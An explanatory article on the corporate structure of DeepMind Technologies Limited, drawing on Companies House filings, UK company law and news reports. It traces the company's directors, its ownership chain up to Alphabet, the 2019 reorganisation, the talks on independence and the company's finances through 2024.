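# Registered directors and corporate control of DeepMind Technologies Limited

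## The company and what its public filings record

DeepMind Technologies Limited is the British company through which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the artificial intelligence laboratory DeepMind in 2010. Google bought it in 2014. Like other UK companies, it must report its directors, its controlling owners and its yearly accounts to Companies House, the government agency that keeps the national register. The law requires the agency to open this information to public inspection (Companies House, 2019). The filings show, with dates, who has held legal office in the company and who has controlled its votes, but they show less clearly who runs the laboratory day to day.

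The company was incorporated on 23 September 2010 as Friars 2022 Limited, according to a January 2025 copy of Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*. It began with one director, the solicitor Tom Pickthorn, and a secretarial services firm as company secretary. This looks like a shelf company, one that a law firm forms in advance and passes to a client who needs a company quickly. It took its present name on 15 November 2010. Companies House's *Filing history for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* has three entries for 8 December: Pickthorn's departure, Hassabis's appointment as a director and Suleyman's as secretary. DeepMind is a private company limited by shares, which means that it may not offer its shares to the public and that its owners' liability for its debts is limited to whatever they still owe on their shares.

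People use the name "DeepMind" for both DeepMind Technologies Limited and Google DeepMind. DeepMind Technologies Limited is a legal person that can sign contracts and owe money in its own name. Google DeepMind is a research division of Alphabet Inc., which formed it in April 2023 from DeepMind and Google Brain, Google's own AI research group. The division has no separate legal existence, so it has no entry at Companies House, no registered directors and no statutory accounts. Alphabet, the company at the top of the group, is a Delaware corporation with publicly traded shares and its own board.

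DeepMind Technologies Limited's *Published reports* (2026) on payment practices, filed on 28 July 2026, give figures that add up to about £15 million paid to suppliers in the first half of the year. The company typically buys on the Google group's standard terms, and its description of how it handles disputed invoices refers throughout to "Google".

### The office of director

A registered director is a person whom Companies House lists as a director. Under Part 10 of the *Companies Act 2006*, a private company needs only one director, and at least one must be a human being. Directors owe their general duties to the company (section 170), not to the shareholder who chose them or the researchers the company may employ. They must follow the company's constitution and use their powers only for the purposes for which they were given (section 171). Other sections require them to exercise independent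 judgment and reasonable care, avoid conflicts of interest, refuse benefits from third parties and declare any interest in the company's transactions.

Section 172 of the *Companies Act 2006* sets the general aim. A director must act in whatever way he or she believes, in good faith, will most likely make the company succeed for the benefit of its members as a whole, "members" here meaning shareholders. In doing so the director must have regard to several other matters:

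- the likely long-term consequences of a decision
- the interests of employees
- relationships with suppliers, customers and others
- the effect on the community and the environment
- the company's reputation for high standards of conduct
- fairness between members

The government's explanatory notes to the *Companies Act 2006* call this principle "enlightened shareholder value". According to the notes, the director decides what counts as success, so that courts do not decide business strategy, but must give the listed factors more than token consideration. The director weighs the interests of employees and the public as part of a decision whose purpose is to benefit the shareholders.

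In a company with a single shareholder, "members as a whole" means the parent, and the requirement of fairness between members has almost no application. The directors' duty to the company will then usually match the owner's wishes, but two parts of section 172 cover situations where it might not. Subsection (3) preserves the rules that require directors to consider creditors in certain circumstances, above all insolvency. Subsection (2) applies to companies with purposes other than their members' benefit, and requires directors to pursue those purposes instead. Charities are the obvious example, but according to the explanatory notes, any company can have "unselfish" objectives that prevail over members' interests, and the directors decide in good faith what those objectives are and how far they extend. Subsection (2) would therefore be relevant to a laboratory that wanted to bind its board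 to a public mission.

Shareholders can also remove a director before the end of the term under section 168. This takes an ordinary resolution, which requires more than half the votes, as the law firm RWK Goodman explains in *A company's statutory right to remove a director* (2018). No agreement between the company and the director can block it. The shareholders must vote at a meeting, after special notice, because the director has a right to be heard, according to the official note on section 168. The director can also ask the company to circulate a written defence. If a parent company holds all the votes, these protections give the director little more than a hearing. Section 168 preserves any claim the director has to compensation and any other power of removal the parent may have, for instance under the company's articles.

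### When a parent instructs the board

Section 251 of the Act defines a "shadow director" as a person whose directions or instructions the directors are accustomed to follow. Lawyers and other professional advisers do not become shadow directors just by giving advice. Shadow directors also owe the general duties, so far as those duties can apply to them.

Section 251(3) provides that a corporate parent is not a shadow director merely because its subsidiary's board habitually follows its instructions, at least for the purposes of three chapters of the Act: those on directors' general duties, on transactions that need the members' approval, and on contracts with a sole member who is also a director. Without this exception, the definition would cover many parent companies, since subsidiaries exist largely to do what their parents want. Alphabet, or a holding company beneath it, could therefore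 routinely instruct DeepMind's directors without owing the company a director's duties for that reason alone.

The exception protects only a "body corporate", so an individual executive who habitually gave the board personal instructions could not rely on it. It also applies to only three chapters of the Act. The rule on notifying the registrar of a new director, for example, is outside those chapters. If a company fails to do so without reasonable excuse, its officers in default commit an offence, and a shadow director counts as an officer for that purpose. Most importantly, the exception does not protect the directors themselves. A director who carries out the parent's instructions still owes every duty to the company and must honestly believe that each instruction serves it.

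### The filings and how to read them

The company's filings at Companies House are short standard forms, each with a code, and longer documents such as accounts. The examples below come from a copy of Companies House's *Filing history for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* that ends in October 2023.

| Filing | What the company reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment (AP01) or termination (TM01) of a director | Who took or left office, and when | Ronan Harris left on 25 October 2022; filed the next day |
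| Change of a director's details (CH01) | New particulars, such as an address | Change of 1 March 2017; filed 26 September 2019 |
| Confirmation statement (CS01) | Once a year, that its information on the register is up to date | Statement of 23 September 2023, "with no updates" |
| Notice of a new (PSC02) or former (PSC07) controlling entity | Who gained or lost registrable control, and when | Both on 4 November 2019; filed 11 November 2019 |
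| Annual accounts (AA), or an amended set (AAMD) | Finances for the year to 31 December | 2021 accounts filed 27 September 2022, amended set 13 October 2022 |

Before 30 June 2016, companies filed an annual return, which listed their officers, share capital and shareholders at a given date. The confirmation statement that replaced it contains less information, and its wording can mislead. DeepMind made its September 2023 statement "with no updates", although one director had left and another had joined since the previous statement. Companies report changes of director on separate forms as they happen, so the phrase covers only information that the statement itself would include.

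Each event also has two dates, the day it took effect and the day the filing reached the register. A company now has 14 days to report a change of director or of a director's details. The gap is usually short, but the company reported the 2017 change in Harris's details more than two and a half years late. Anyone who checked the register in 2018 would have found the old details, with no sign that a filing was missing.

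Annual accounts contain most of what the forms leave out: income and costs, dealings with the rest of the group, the names of the immediate and ultimate parents, and the section 172 statement, in which the directors of a large company describe how they took account of the factors listed above. The company has generally filed its accounts around nine months after the end of the year they cover. It filed those for 2024 on 2 October 2025, according to the filing list on *DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, a page on the commercial site CompTrack. Such sites are convenient for checking dates, but it is risky to rely on them for much else. For example, the same page lists the company's 2024 turnover as £1,325 million in one place and its revenue as £142.3 million in another.

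### People with significant control

Since 6 April 2016 most UK companies have had to identify their "people with significant control", or PSCs. The government's guidance, *Register of People with Significant Control* (2025), lists five conditions, and anyone who meets at least one is a PSC. The first three are holding more than 25% of the shares, holding more than 25% of the votes, and having the right to appoint or remove a majority of the directors. A person can meet these three directly or through other companies. The fourth covers anyone who otherwise has, or uses, "significant influence or control", and the fifth applies the same tests to people who control a trust or a firm without legal personality.

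Strictly, a PSC is an individual. When a company's owner is another company, a different procedure applies, which accounts for an entry that might look like a change of owner. The owned company works up its chain of ownership to the first "relevant legal entity". That entity must meet one of the five conditions and must also be subject to disclosure rules, either because it has to report its own PSCs in the UK or because its voting shares trade on a recognised market in the UK, the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United States, Japan or Israel. An unlisted foreign holding company normally fails the second test and is skipped. Once the owned company finds a relevant legal entity that holds the whole interest above it, it reports that entity and can stop. The rule is in section 790C of the *Companies Act 2006*.

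An April 2024 copy of Companies House's *People for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* lists Alphabet as the controlling entity from 6 April 2016 to 4 November 2019, and DeepMind Holdings Limited, a UK company, from then on. Both are recorded as holding 75% or more of the votes and the right to appoint or remove directors. The first date is the day the people with significant control (PSC) regime began, more than two years after Google bought the company. Alphabet need not have given up any control for the entry to change in 2019. A UK holding company has to report its own PSCs, so it can itself be listed as a controlling entity, and inserting one anywhere between Alphabet and the company is enough to take Alphabet's name off the entry. To find the ultimate owner, a reader has to look up the PSCs of DeepMind Holdings or check the accounts.

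### What an entry proves

An entry on the register is evidence of what the company reported. For the company's first thirteen years, Companies House did not generally check whether these reports were accurate. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 gave the registrar wider powers, in force since March 2024, to question filings, ask for evidence and reject what looks wrong. Since 18 November 2025, individuals have also had to verify their identity before acting as directors, with transitional arrangements for those already in office. Individual persons with significant control (PSCs) must verify theirs too.

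Identity checks make it harder to register an invented person or borrow someone's name, but they do not test whether the person attends meetings, understands the business or makes any decisions. The company remains responsible for the content of its filings. According to the government's *Summary guidance for companies* (2025), its officers must confirm each year that its PSC information is accurate. Failing to provide accurate PSC information without a reasonable excuse is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, which deters lying about ownership but does less to prevent carelessness.

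A person becomes a director by appointment, not registration, and the company gives notice afterwards. Since November 2025, if the company misses the 14-day deadline for giving notice, the new director may not act until it does so, but anything the director does in the meantime remains valid.

The register does not record job titles such as "CEO of Google DeepMind". A company must now supply personal details about each director, such as name, nationality and country of residence. Older entries also give an occupation, but these are little help in identifying job titles. Companies House's list of the company's officers gives Hassabis's occupation as "Neuroscientist" and both Legg's and Suleyman's as "None". A head of the division appears at Companies House only if they also hold a registrable office in a UK company or meet one of the PSC conditions.

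The second route rarely applies to an employee. The government's *Statutory guidance on the meaning of "significant influence or control" over companies* (2026) counts regularly steering a board from outside as significant influence, and expressly includes shadow directors. But it normally excepts people who act as employees and nominees of an employer that controls the company, including that employer's chief executive. The exception does not apply if the role differs materially from the usual one, as when a director also owns intellectual property vital to the business and uses it to influence decisions. An executive who directs research on Alphabet's behalf, without such leverage, could therefore have great authority over the laboratory's work and never appear in the company's filings.

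## The replacement of the board in 2014 and the directors since

Fourteen people have served as directors of DeepMind Technologies Limited, according to Companies House's list of its officers as of 17 November 2025. Eight joined before Google bought the company, and six joined on or after 24 January 2014, the day the whole board changed. The occupations below come from the register.

| Director | Occupation on the register | Appointed | Left |
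|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Pickthorn | Solicitor | 23 September 2010 | 7 December 2010 |
| Demis Hassabis (founder) | Neuroscientist | 7 December 2010 | 24 January 2014 |
| David Gammon | None | 23 February 2011 | 23 December 2011 |
| Luke Nosek (investor) | Venture capitalist | 23 February 2011 | 24 January 2014 |
| Shane Legg (founder) | None | 23 December 2011 | 24 January 2014 |
| Mustafa Suleyman (founder) | None | 23 December 2011 | 24 January 2014 |
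| Jaan Tallinn (investor) | Investor | 23 December 2011 | 24 January 2014 |
| Bart Swanson | Executive | 11 June 2013 | 24 January 2014 |
| Kenneth Yi | Attorney | 24 January 2014 | In office on 17 November 2025 |
| Graham Law | Corporate director | 24 January 2014 | 16 November 2015 |
| Daniel Brunton | Solicitor | 24 January 2014 | 7 June 2016 |
| Paul Manicle | Regional controller | 16 November 2015 | 16 November 2015 |
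| Ronan Harris | Company director | 16 November 2015 | 25 October 2022 |
| Valentine Bohan | Business executive | 29 December 2022 | In office on 17 November 2025 |

The company has also had three secretaries. A private company doesn't have to have a secretary, and the role mostly involves records and filings. M&R Secretarial Services Limited was secretary from 23 September to 7 December 2010, followed by Suleyman until 24 January 2014. Taylor Wessing Secretaries Limited took over that day and was still secretary on 17 November 2025.

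### The board before the sale

Pickthorn was the only director for the company's first eleven weeks, and Hassabis was the only one for the next eleven. Gammon and Nosek joined on the same day in February 2011. Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, was a partner at Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that invested in DeepMind. For most of 2011, Hassabis served with two directors from outside the founding team. Legg had not yet joined the board, and Suleyman was company secretary but not a director.

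On 23 December 2011, Gammon left the board and Legg, Suleyman and Tallinn joined. Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, had also invested in DeepMind. The founders now held three of the five seats. They lost this majority in June 2013, when Swanson joined as the sixth director. The register lists Gammon's occupation as "None" and Swanson's as "Executive", which does not show whether either represented an investor.

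### 24 January 2014

On 24 January 2014 all six directors left the board: Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman, Nosek, Tallinn and Swanson. Three new directors, Yi, Law and Brunton, took office the same day. Yi was a lawyer at Google's head office in California. Law lived in Ireland and had a business address at Google's Irish arm. Brunton, a solicitor, shared a business address with the new company secretary, Taylor Wessing Secretaries, so he probably came from the law firm Taylor Wessing.

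Two days later, on Sunday 26 January, Google publicly confirmed that it was buying DeepMind. The sale therefore probably completed on or very close to Friday 24 January, although the list of officers does not record it. The company had 14 days to report the change of board, so the change may not have appeared on the register before Google's announcement.

Companies House marks all six directors as "Resigned", but it uses that word for every director whose appointment has ended, including any the shareholders removed. Resignation is much more likely than removal here, because a sale contract commonly requires outgoing directors to hand over letters of resignation at completion. The buyer then does not need to use the section 168 procedure.

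A buyer has practical reasons to replace the board of a company it has just bought. Directors who represented investors no longer have an investment to look after. The new owner wants directors who will quickly approve accounts, contracts with other group companies and transfers of assets, in line with group policy. Its own lawyers and finance staff often do this for other subsidiaries already. Founders who leave the board but stay on as managers avoid the paperwork and personal liability of being a director. If they stayed on the board, they might also face a conflict of interest, for example if the buyer still owed them money under the sale agreement.

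None of these reasons requires a buyer to remove the founders. An owner with all the votes can leave them on the board and still control the company, because it can dismiss them later. Google gained that control by buying the shares, whoever sat on the board, so the founders' departure is weak evidence that Google wanted to sideline them.

No founder appears as a director after that day, at least up to 17 November 2025, but Hassabis continued to run the laboratory. A board can delegate the management of a business to people who are not directors. According to DeepMind's statement for 2024, *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*, its board delegates day-to-day operational decisions to management. The ethics board that Google promised at the time of the sale was separate from this statutory board.

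### Changes since the sale

Harris replaced Law on 16 November 2015. Manicle joined and left the board that same day. Google may have changed its mind about whom to appoint, or the company may have filed the appointment by mistake and reversed it. Manicle later joined the board of the company's parent, DeepMind Holdings, and Companies House still listed both Manicle and Yi as directors there in February 2025.

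Brunton left on 7 June 2016, and Yi and Harris were the only directors until Harris left on 25 October 2022. Yi was then the sole director, the legal minimum, for 65 days until Bohan joined on 29 December. The company reported Bohan's appointment the same day. The filing history at Companies House has no entries between the reports of Harris's departure and Bohan's appointment.

UK law does not require directors to live in the country. The register lists Yi as resident in the United States and Bohan in Ireland. According to those entries, the company had no director living in the UK from Harris's departure until at least November 2025.

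Bohan's appointment was also the most recent change of director on the November 2025 list. It came about four months before Alphabet combined DeepMind and Google Brain in April 2023, so the merger did not bring anyone from either laboratory onto the board. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024), which covers 2023, names Yi and Bohan as the directors throughout that year and up to 24 September 2024. The report for 2024 names the same two up to 23 July 2025. Bohan signed both on behalf of the board.

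### What Yi, Harris and Bohan did at Google

Yi worked on Google's own corporate affairs. On 30 December 2013, he signed a letter as "Corporate Counsel and Assistant Secretary" of Google Inc., in correspondence published by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2014). An assistant secretary in an American corporation helps to keep its records and sign its formal documents. Two shareholders had proposed that Google require a majority of votes cast to elect a director. Yi argued in the letter that Google could leave their proposal off the ballot because it duplicated one from a Kansas City firefighters' pension fund. The SEC's staff accepted the argument on 22 January 2014, two days before Yi's appointment to DeepMind's board.

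By January 2015 Yi was "Senior Corporate Counsel and Assistant Secretary", according to a similar letter published by the SEC (2015) about a proposal on political spending. That June, the Kentucky Secretary of State's *Annual Report* (2015) for Google North America Inc., a Delaware company, listed him as its president. For an in-house lawyer, this was more probably another formal office in a subsidiary than a senior business post. These documents do not show his title after 2015. By November 2025 he had been a director of DeepMind for almost twelve years, compared with a little over three for Hassabis.

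Harris joined Google's Dublin headquarters for Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2005 and worked on expanding advertising sales, according to the Royal Television Society's *Ronan Harris*. Silicon Republic reported that he became vice-president for large customer sales in the region in 2012. He became head of Google Ireland in 2015, the year he joined DeepMind's board, according to Newstalk's *Ronan Harris appointed Managing Director of Google in UK and Ireland*. The Irish Times' *Fionnuala Meehan to replace Ronan Harris as Google head* describes the Irish post as "site lead".

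Harris moved to London as managing director for the UK and Ireland in 2016. This move may be reflected in the March 2017 change to his registered details, which the company reported so late. He kept his seat at DeepMind when he changed jobs within Google but gave it up shortly before joining Snap, the company behind Snapchat, in November 2022, which suggests that he held it as a Google employee. None of these accounts of his career mentions a role in AI research.

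Bohan's job at Google is harder to establish. A November 2024 copy of Companies House's *Valentine Anthony BOHAN* lists eleven other directorships, and one entry gives Google Ireland Limited as a point of contact. Most of the entries from 2019 and 2020 give Bohan's occupation as "International Payroll Manager". Those from 2021 and 2022 give "Business Executive" or "Finance Director". These descriptions suggest a career in finance and administration, but Google may not have used them as job titles.

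Several of the eleven companies on Bohan's list, including Fitbit, Looker, Elastifile and Velostrata, are British arms of businesses that Google bought. By November 2024 four of the eleven had dissolved and four more were in liquidation, but Bohan had resigned from only one. This is what one would expect if Google puts a member of staff on the boards of acquired companies and keeps that person there until it closes them. The list also includes Isomorphic Labs, the Alphabet drug-discovery company that Hassabis founded. It omits DeepMind Technologies itself, probably because Companies House can hold more than one record for the same person, so it may omit other companies too.

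According to DeepMind's accounts for 2024, each director had an indemnity covering certain liabilities to outsiders, as far as the law permits. Alphabet's group also maintained liability insurance for directors and officers. Such protection is common and does not remove a director's duties, but it makes the post easier for an employee to accept.

### The board after November 2025

The full list of directors is current to 17 November 2025. Bohan later approved the payment practices report that DeepMind filed on 28 July 2026. The rules require a director to approve these reports, so Bohan was almost certainly still a director then. The report does not show whether Yi was also still a director, or whether anyone else had joined the board. It also predates Hassabis's change of role in August 2026, so it cannot show whether any appointment followed.

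## The new companies of 2019 and the chain of ownership to Alphabet

### Shareholders before and after the 2014 sale

Before the sale, the founders and several investors owned DeepMind. Founders Fund, the venture capital firm where Nosek was a partner, held 4,490,487 of the 16,406,358 shares, or 27.4%. Hassabis held 3,435,605, or 20.9%. These figures come from Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*, which relied on an annual return at Companies House. If every share carried one vote, Founders Fund and Hassabis together held just under half the votes.

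Pulse puts the price at about $600 million. If every share had earned the same amount, Founders Fund would have received about $164 million and Hassabis about $126 million, but the shares may not have had equal rights. Venture investors often hold preferred shares, which pay out first or on better terms. Companies House filings show that the company issued new shares four times in 2013. The company also reported a change in the rights attached to some shares on 19 December, five weeks before the sale.

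The annual return does not show which part of Google then held the shares. In April 2026 CompTrack's list of shareholders had two names, DeepMind Holdings Limited with one share and Google Ireland Holdings Unlimited Company with none. When a company updates its list of shareholders, it includes those who have disposed of their shares since the previous list, so Google Ireland Holdings was probably the direct owner until 2019. An unlisted Irish company does not normally qualify for the UK register of controlling entities, which would explain why the entry from April 2016 named Alphabet instead.

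### The reorganisation of 2019

On 30 August 2019 the Alphabet group formed two British companies, DeepMind Holdings Limited and DeepMind Labs Limited. Both began with Yi and Manicle as directors and the same corporate secretary, according to the Companies House lists *People for DEEPMIND HOLDINGS LIMITED* and *People for DEEPMIND LABS LIMITED* from February 2025. Over the next ten weeks the group changed DeepMind's share capital, moved some of its intellectual property elsewhere and placed DeepMind Holdings above DeepMind in the chain of ownership. Some of the dates below come from City AM's *Google AI unit reports huge losses* and Menna's *DEEPMIND LABS LIMITED*, a page of register data on a commercial site.

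| Date in 2019 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 30 August | Formation of DeepMind Holdings and DeepMind Labs | Companies House |
| 24 October | Issue of new shares in DeepMind Technologies, reportedly for £525 million | Companies House; amount from CompTrack |
| 28 October | Resolutions, solvency statement and new statement of capital | Companies House |
| 31 October | Transfer of intellectual property to another group company | City AM |
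| 4 November | DeepMind Holdings replaces Alphabet as the company's PSC | Companies House |
| 6 November | DeepMind Holdings becomes the PSC of DeepMind Labs, where Alphabet had been the first | Menna |

The documents of 28 October are the ones a private company files to reduce its share capital without going to court. Every director has to sign the solvency statement, which declares that the company can pay its debts now and over the following year. Yi and Harris were the only directors at the time.

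The £525 million needs more caution, because only CompTrack gives it and that site also carries figures that are plainly wrong. It lists 5.25 billion new shares at 10p each, without showing whether the buyer paid in cash. The company's losses offer a rough check:

- It lost £302.2 million in 2017 and £470.2 million in 2018, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million*.
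- It lost another £476.6 million in 2019, as Thomson (2020) reported in *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount*.
- Its accumulated deficit on 1 January 2021 was £833.9 million, according to the accounts for 2022 from DeepMind (2023).

The three years of losses total £1,249 million, about £415 million more than the remaining deficit, and any losses from before 2017 would widen the gap. A profit in 2020 could have closed some of it, but probably not most, since the company made only £102 million in 2021. A capital reduction would explain the rest, which makes the reported figure plausible. A company that cancels share capital can usually set the amount against past losses, so issuing £525 million of shares and cancelling them four days later would have cut the deficit by that much.

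### The transfer of intellectual property

Three days after the capital reduction, the company "distributed intellectual property assets which had a nil book value" to another part of the group, according to the 2019 accounts as quoted by City AM. A company with a large deficit generally cannot distribute assets to its owners, so the company may have issued the shares and reduced its capital to prepare for the transfer.

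City AM connects the transfer with Google's takeover of DeepMind's health business, which had contracts with the National Health Service and an app for hospital staff called Streams. That may be right, but the sentence it quotes does not mention health. The assets could have been valuable despite their nil book value, because the company records research costs as expenses when it incurs them, and an invention made in its own laboratory would normally have no value in its accounts. The transfer could have covered a few health products or much of the laboratory's research.

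The company's later finances make a broad transfer more likely. In 2019 its turnover was £265.5 million, against administrative expenses of £717 million. By 2021 turnover had reached £1,365 million and exceeded expenses. According to its 2022 accounts, DeepMind charges other group companies for research at cost plus a margin. In such arrangements the customer usually owns the results. If so here, the company's directors oversee a business that does research for Google but may own little of what it produces.

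Tax may have been another reason for the reorganisation. Google Ireland Holdings had been central to the "double Irish", an arrangement through which Google moved profits from Ireland to Bermuda. Google was winding this arrangement down around the end of 2019, so it would have made sense to move the shares in DeepMind to a different owner at the same time.

### One share and a £1.1 billion contribution

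DeepMind Technologies had more than five billion shares in October 2019, if CompTrack's figure is right. Its accounts for 2024 list only one, an ordinary share of £0.0001 with one vote. The balance sheet rounds this share capital to zero. DeepMind Holdings owns the share and so casts the only vote at any shareholders' meeting.

Almost all the money Google has left in the company as its owner appears under another heading, a "capital contribution" of £1,114.8 million. This is money that an owner gives a company without receiving shares or a right to repayment. The amount was the same at the end of 2024 as on 1 January 2021, so it must date from 2020 or earlier.

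The capital contribution is almost certainly a cancelled loan. Bloomberg reported that DeepMind owed about £1.04 billion at the end of 2018, due for repayment in 2019. According to Thomson, Google's Irish arm waived a loan of £1.1 billion, including interest, during 2019. Further borrowing and interest could account for the difference between the two amounts. When a parent company waives a debt, DeepMind's accounting policy is to record the benefit as a capital contribution, not as income. The company could therefore report a large loss in the same year that Google forgave it more than £1 billion.

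The accounts for 2022 call the contribution "irrevocable, non-refundable and unconditional in all respects". Google therefore can't demand repayment, but as an owner it can probably recover some of the money through dividends. In 2023 the company paid a dividend of £175 million on its one share, although it had begun the year with accumulated losses of £671 million and made a profit of only £113 million. UK law permits dividends only from accumulated profits minus accumulated losses, so the directors presumably counted at least part of the capital contribution as distributable.

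### From DeepMind Holdings to Alphabet

Alphabet kept its control when DeepMind Holdings replaced it in the PSC entry on 4 November 2019, because the new parent was itself part of the Alphabet group. DeepMind's accounts for 2024 identify three companies above DeepMind Technologies:

- DeepMind Holdings Limited is the immediate parent and owns all of the company.
- Google LLC, an American company, is an intermediate parent.
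- Alphabet Inc. is the ultimate parent and the "ultimate controlling party".

The accounts mention Google LLC only because it has promised the company financial support. They do not identify the direct owner of DeepMind Holdings or show how many other companies lie between it and Alphabet. Alphabet's are the only consolidated accounts (accounts that combine the finances of a parent and its subsidiaries) that include DeepMind Technologies, so consolidated accounts do not provide this information either.

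DeepMind Holdings' own PSC entry may not show the missing companies either, because such entries normally omit unlisted foreign companies like Google LLC. Unless there is another UK company in between, the entry should name Alphabet. To find every link, a reader would need DeepMind Holdings' shareholder list and then the records of each company above it, some of which are probably registered in places that publish less than the UK.

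On paper, the directors of DeepMind Holdings decide who sits on DeepMind Technologies' board. In February 2025 those directors were still Yi and Manicle, and Yi also sat on that board. Both gave Google addresses, and they would be unlikely to choose board members against Alphabet's wishes.

According to CompTrack, DeepMind Holdings was still the company's only shareholder with any shares in April 2026. The site also lists a change to DeepMind Holdings' PSC entry that took effect on 21 October 2024 but reached the register more than eleven months later, on 30 September 2025. The change may have been only a new address, but it is another example of the register lagging behind events.

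Alphabet has no parent. Its Class A shares carry one vote each, its Class B shares ten and its Class C shares none. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of the Class B shares, which do not trade on the stock market. These shares have long given the two slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes, though neither has had a majority alone. Together they can elect Alphabet's board even if all the other shareholders disagree. The UK company's PSC entry does not name them because the search for a controlling entity ends well below them in the chain of ownership.

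### The ethics board

DeepMind's founders sold their shares and gave up their seats on the company's board, but they also tried to limit Google's control. Google promised an ethics board at the time of the sale. Its members have never become public, according to a March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's article *Google DeepMind*. The ethics board could still have influenced decisions, but outsiders cannot judge how independent it was without knowing who its members were.

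A body of this kind has no special status in company law. The company could give it powers in its articles, such as a veto over certain uses of the technology, but a sole shareholder can rewrite the articles at any time. A contract would be harder for Google to escape if someone outside the group had the right to enforce it. The founders could have held that right as sellers of the company, but they would have had to enforce it against their own employer.

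If an ethics board's powers covered only DeepMind Technologies, the group could avoid its oversight by moving research to another subsidiary. The 2019 transfer shows that the group could move intellectual property out of the company, but not that it did so to avoid oversight.

### The talks on independence

The founders later spent years negotiating with Google for greater independence, and one idea was to give DeepMind nonprofit status. Google ended the talks in 2021, and DeepMind told its staff in late April. Parmy Olson reported this in the Wall Street Journal in May, according to The Verge Today's *Deepmind google independence tensions negotiations wsj report*.

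Real independence would have required Alphabet to give up some of its legal power, for example by transferring votes to people it did not control or accepting a constitution it could not change alone. The company could also have adopted a public mission, which section 172(2) of the Companies Act would have required its directors to pursue. But a mission by itself would have been weak protection while Alphabet could still dismiss those directors and amend the constitution.

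The founders' position was harder because DeepMind had lost about £1.25 billion in the three years to 2019 and depended on Google to cover the losses. As an independent nonprofit, it could not have raised money by selling shares to investors who expect a profit, so it would have needed large donations, income from customers or a long-term commitment from Google. Google had an obvious reason to refuse, because it would have been paying for research while giving up the power to direct it.

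### DeepMind Labs

DeepMind Labs may have been part of this plan. It was a company limited by guarantee, a form without shareholders that nonprofits often use. The group created it during the talks, on the same day as DeepMind Holdings, and registered its business as scientific research. Pairing such a company with a conventional holding company would have suited a laboratory that wanted to combine commercial work with a public mission.

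This is an inference from the company's form and timing, and there is evidence against it. A company limited by guarantee has no shareholders, but it has members who vote, and whoever controls their votes controls the company. DeepMind Labs was controlled first by Alphabet and then by DeepMind Holdings. Its only directors were Yi, Manicle and later Bohan, all of whom also served on the boards of other Google companies. None of them was a founder of DeepMind or came from outside Google.

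Those facts would be strong evidence against a link with the independence talks if DeepMind Labs had been a finished independent laboratory. They are weaker evidence if the group set it up in advance as an empty structure, because Google would have had no reason to hand over control before the two sides agreed. A link seems more likely than not. The full accounts that the company filed in June 2021 and September 2022 would be the best place to check whether it ever employed researchers, held intellectual property or received money.

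The later history of DeepMind Labs fits the same explanation only loosely. Yi and Manicle left its board on 12 July 2021, less than three months after DeepMind told staff that the talks were over, and Bohan became the sole director. The group might have closed the company then if the independence plan had been its only purpose, but it kept the company for almost two more years. The appointment of a liquidator appeared on the register on 14 June 2023, about two months after Alphabet combined DeepMind with Google Brain.

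The register then received a declaration of solvency, in which Bohan, the sole director, stated that the company could pay all its debts. The liquidator reported the final meeting in December 2024, and DeepMind Labs ceased to exist on 10 March 2025, according to Menna.

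## The 2023 merger and the 2026 leadership change beside the company's accounts

### The merger with Google Brain

Alphabet announced the merger of DeepMind and Google Brain on 20 April 2023. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) told staff that the two groups would become "a single, focused unit" under his leadership. The merger was meant to combine their researchers with Google's computing power and simplify decision-making. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had joined DeepMind about ten years earlier and started its deep learning team, would lead a Scientific Board overseeing the direction of research. Like the ethics board of 2014, the Scientific Board had no standing in company law.

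The merger joined teams and managers, but not companies, and DeepMind Technologies kept the same parent and directors.

In its accounts for 2023, DeepMind describes the merger as an "internal alignment of priorities" that had "no impact on the operations of the company". The accounts for 2024 repeat the point. This is probably accurate in a narrow sense, because the company's business was selling research to other Alphabet companies and it continued to do so, though it seems a strange way to describe a reorganisation of two of the world's best-known AI laboratories.

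It is harder to tell whether the merger affected the amounts. Turnover rose by 41% in 2023. The directors attribute that year's rise in expenses to staff costs and do not link it to the merger. Alphabet was competing hard with OpenAI at the time and might have spent more on research even without the merger.

### Selling research at cost plus a margin

All of the company's turnover comes from other companies in the group, which pay it for research and development. Turnover does not include Google's income from products that use the research, such as its Gemini models. The figures below, in millions of pounds, come from the accounts for 2023 and 2024.

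| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnover | 1,080.7 | 1,526.9 | 1,325.4 |
| Administration expenses | 1,009.6 | 1,390.6 | 1,114.3 |
| Turnover minus these expenses | 71.1 | 136.2 | 211.1 |
| Difference as a share of expenses | 7.0% | 9.8% | 18.9% |
| Profit after tax | 60.9 | 112.9 | 173.9 |
| Dividend | None | 175.0 | None |

In 2024 the company charged £1,325.4 million for work that cost it £1,114.3 million. The difference, £211.1 million, was about 19% of the cost, almost twice the 2023 percentage. The accounts do not disclose the margin the company agreed with its customers, so these percentages are only estimates of it. A research tax credit, for example, could reduce the reported costs without changing the agreed margin.

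A change in the mix of costs may explain much of the increase. According to DeepMind's 2024 accounts, staff and related costs rose from £826.2 million to £1,011.9 million, while other administration expenses fell from about £564 million to £102 million. If the company adds a margin to staff costs but passes on its other costs without one, the margin on staff costs would have been about 16% in 2023 and 21% in 2024, a much smaller increase.

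The accounts attribute the fall in expenses to lower "recharges", which are costs that other group companies pay and then bill to DeepMind Technologies. Staff recharges rose, so other recharges must have fallen by more than £460 million. Computing is the most likely, because training AI models is expensive and the company owns almost no equipment. Once researchers from DeepMind and Google Brain were working on the same models, Google may have stopped billing the British company for its share of the computing. That would be a delayed effect of the merger, but it is a guess, because the accounts do not itemise these costs.

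Turnover is therefore a poor measure of how much research the laboratory does. It fell by 13% in 2024, while staff spending rose by 22%. Profit is also a poor measure of the laboratory's success, because it depends on the prices that Alphabet companies charge one another.

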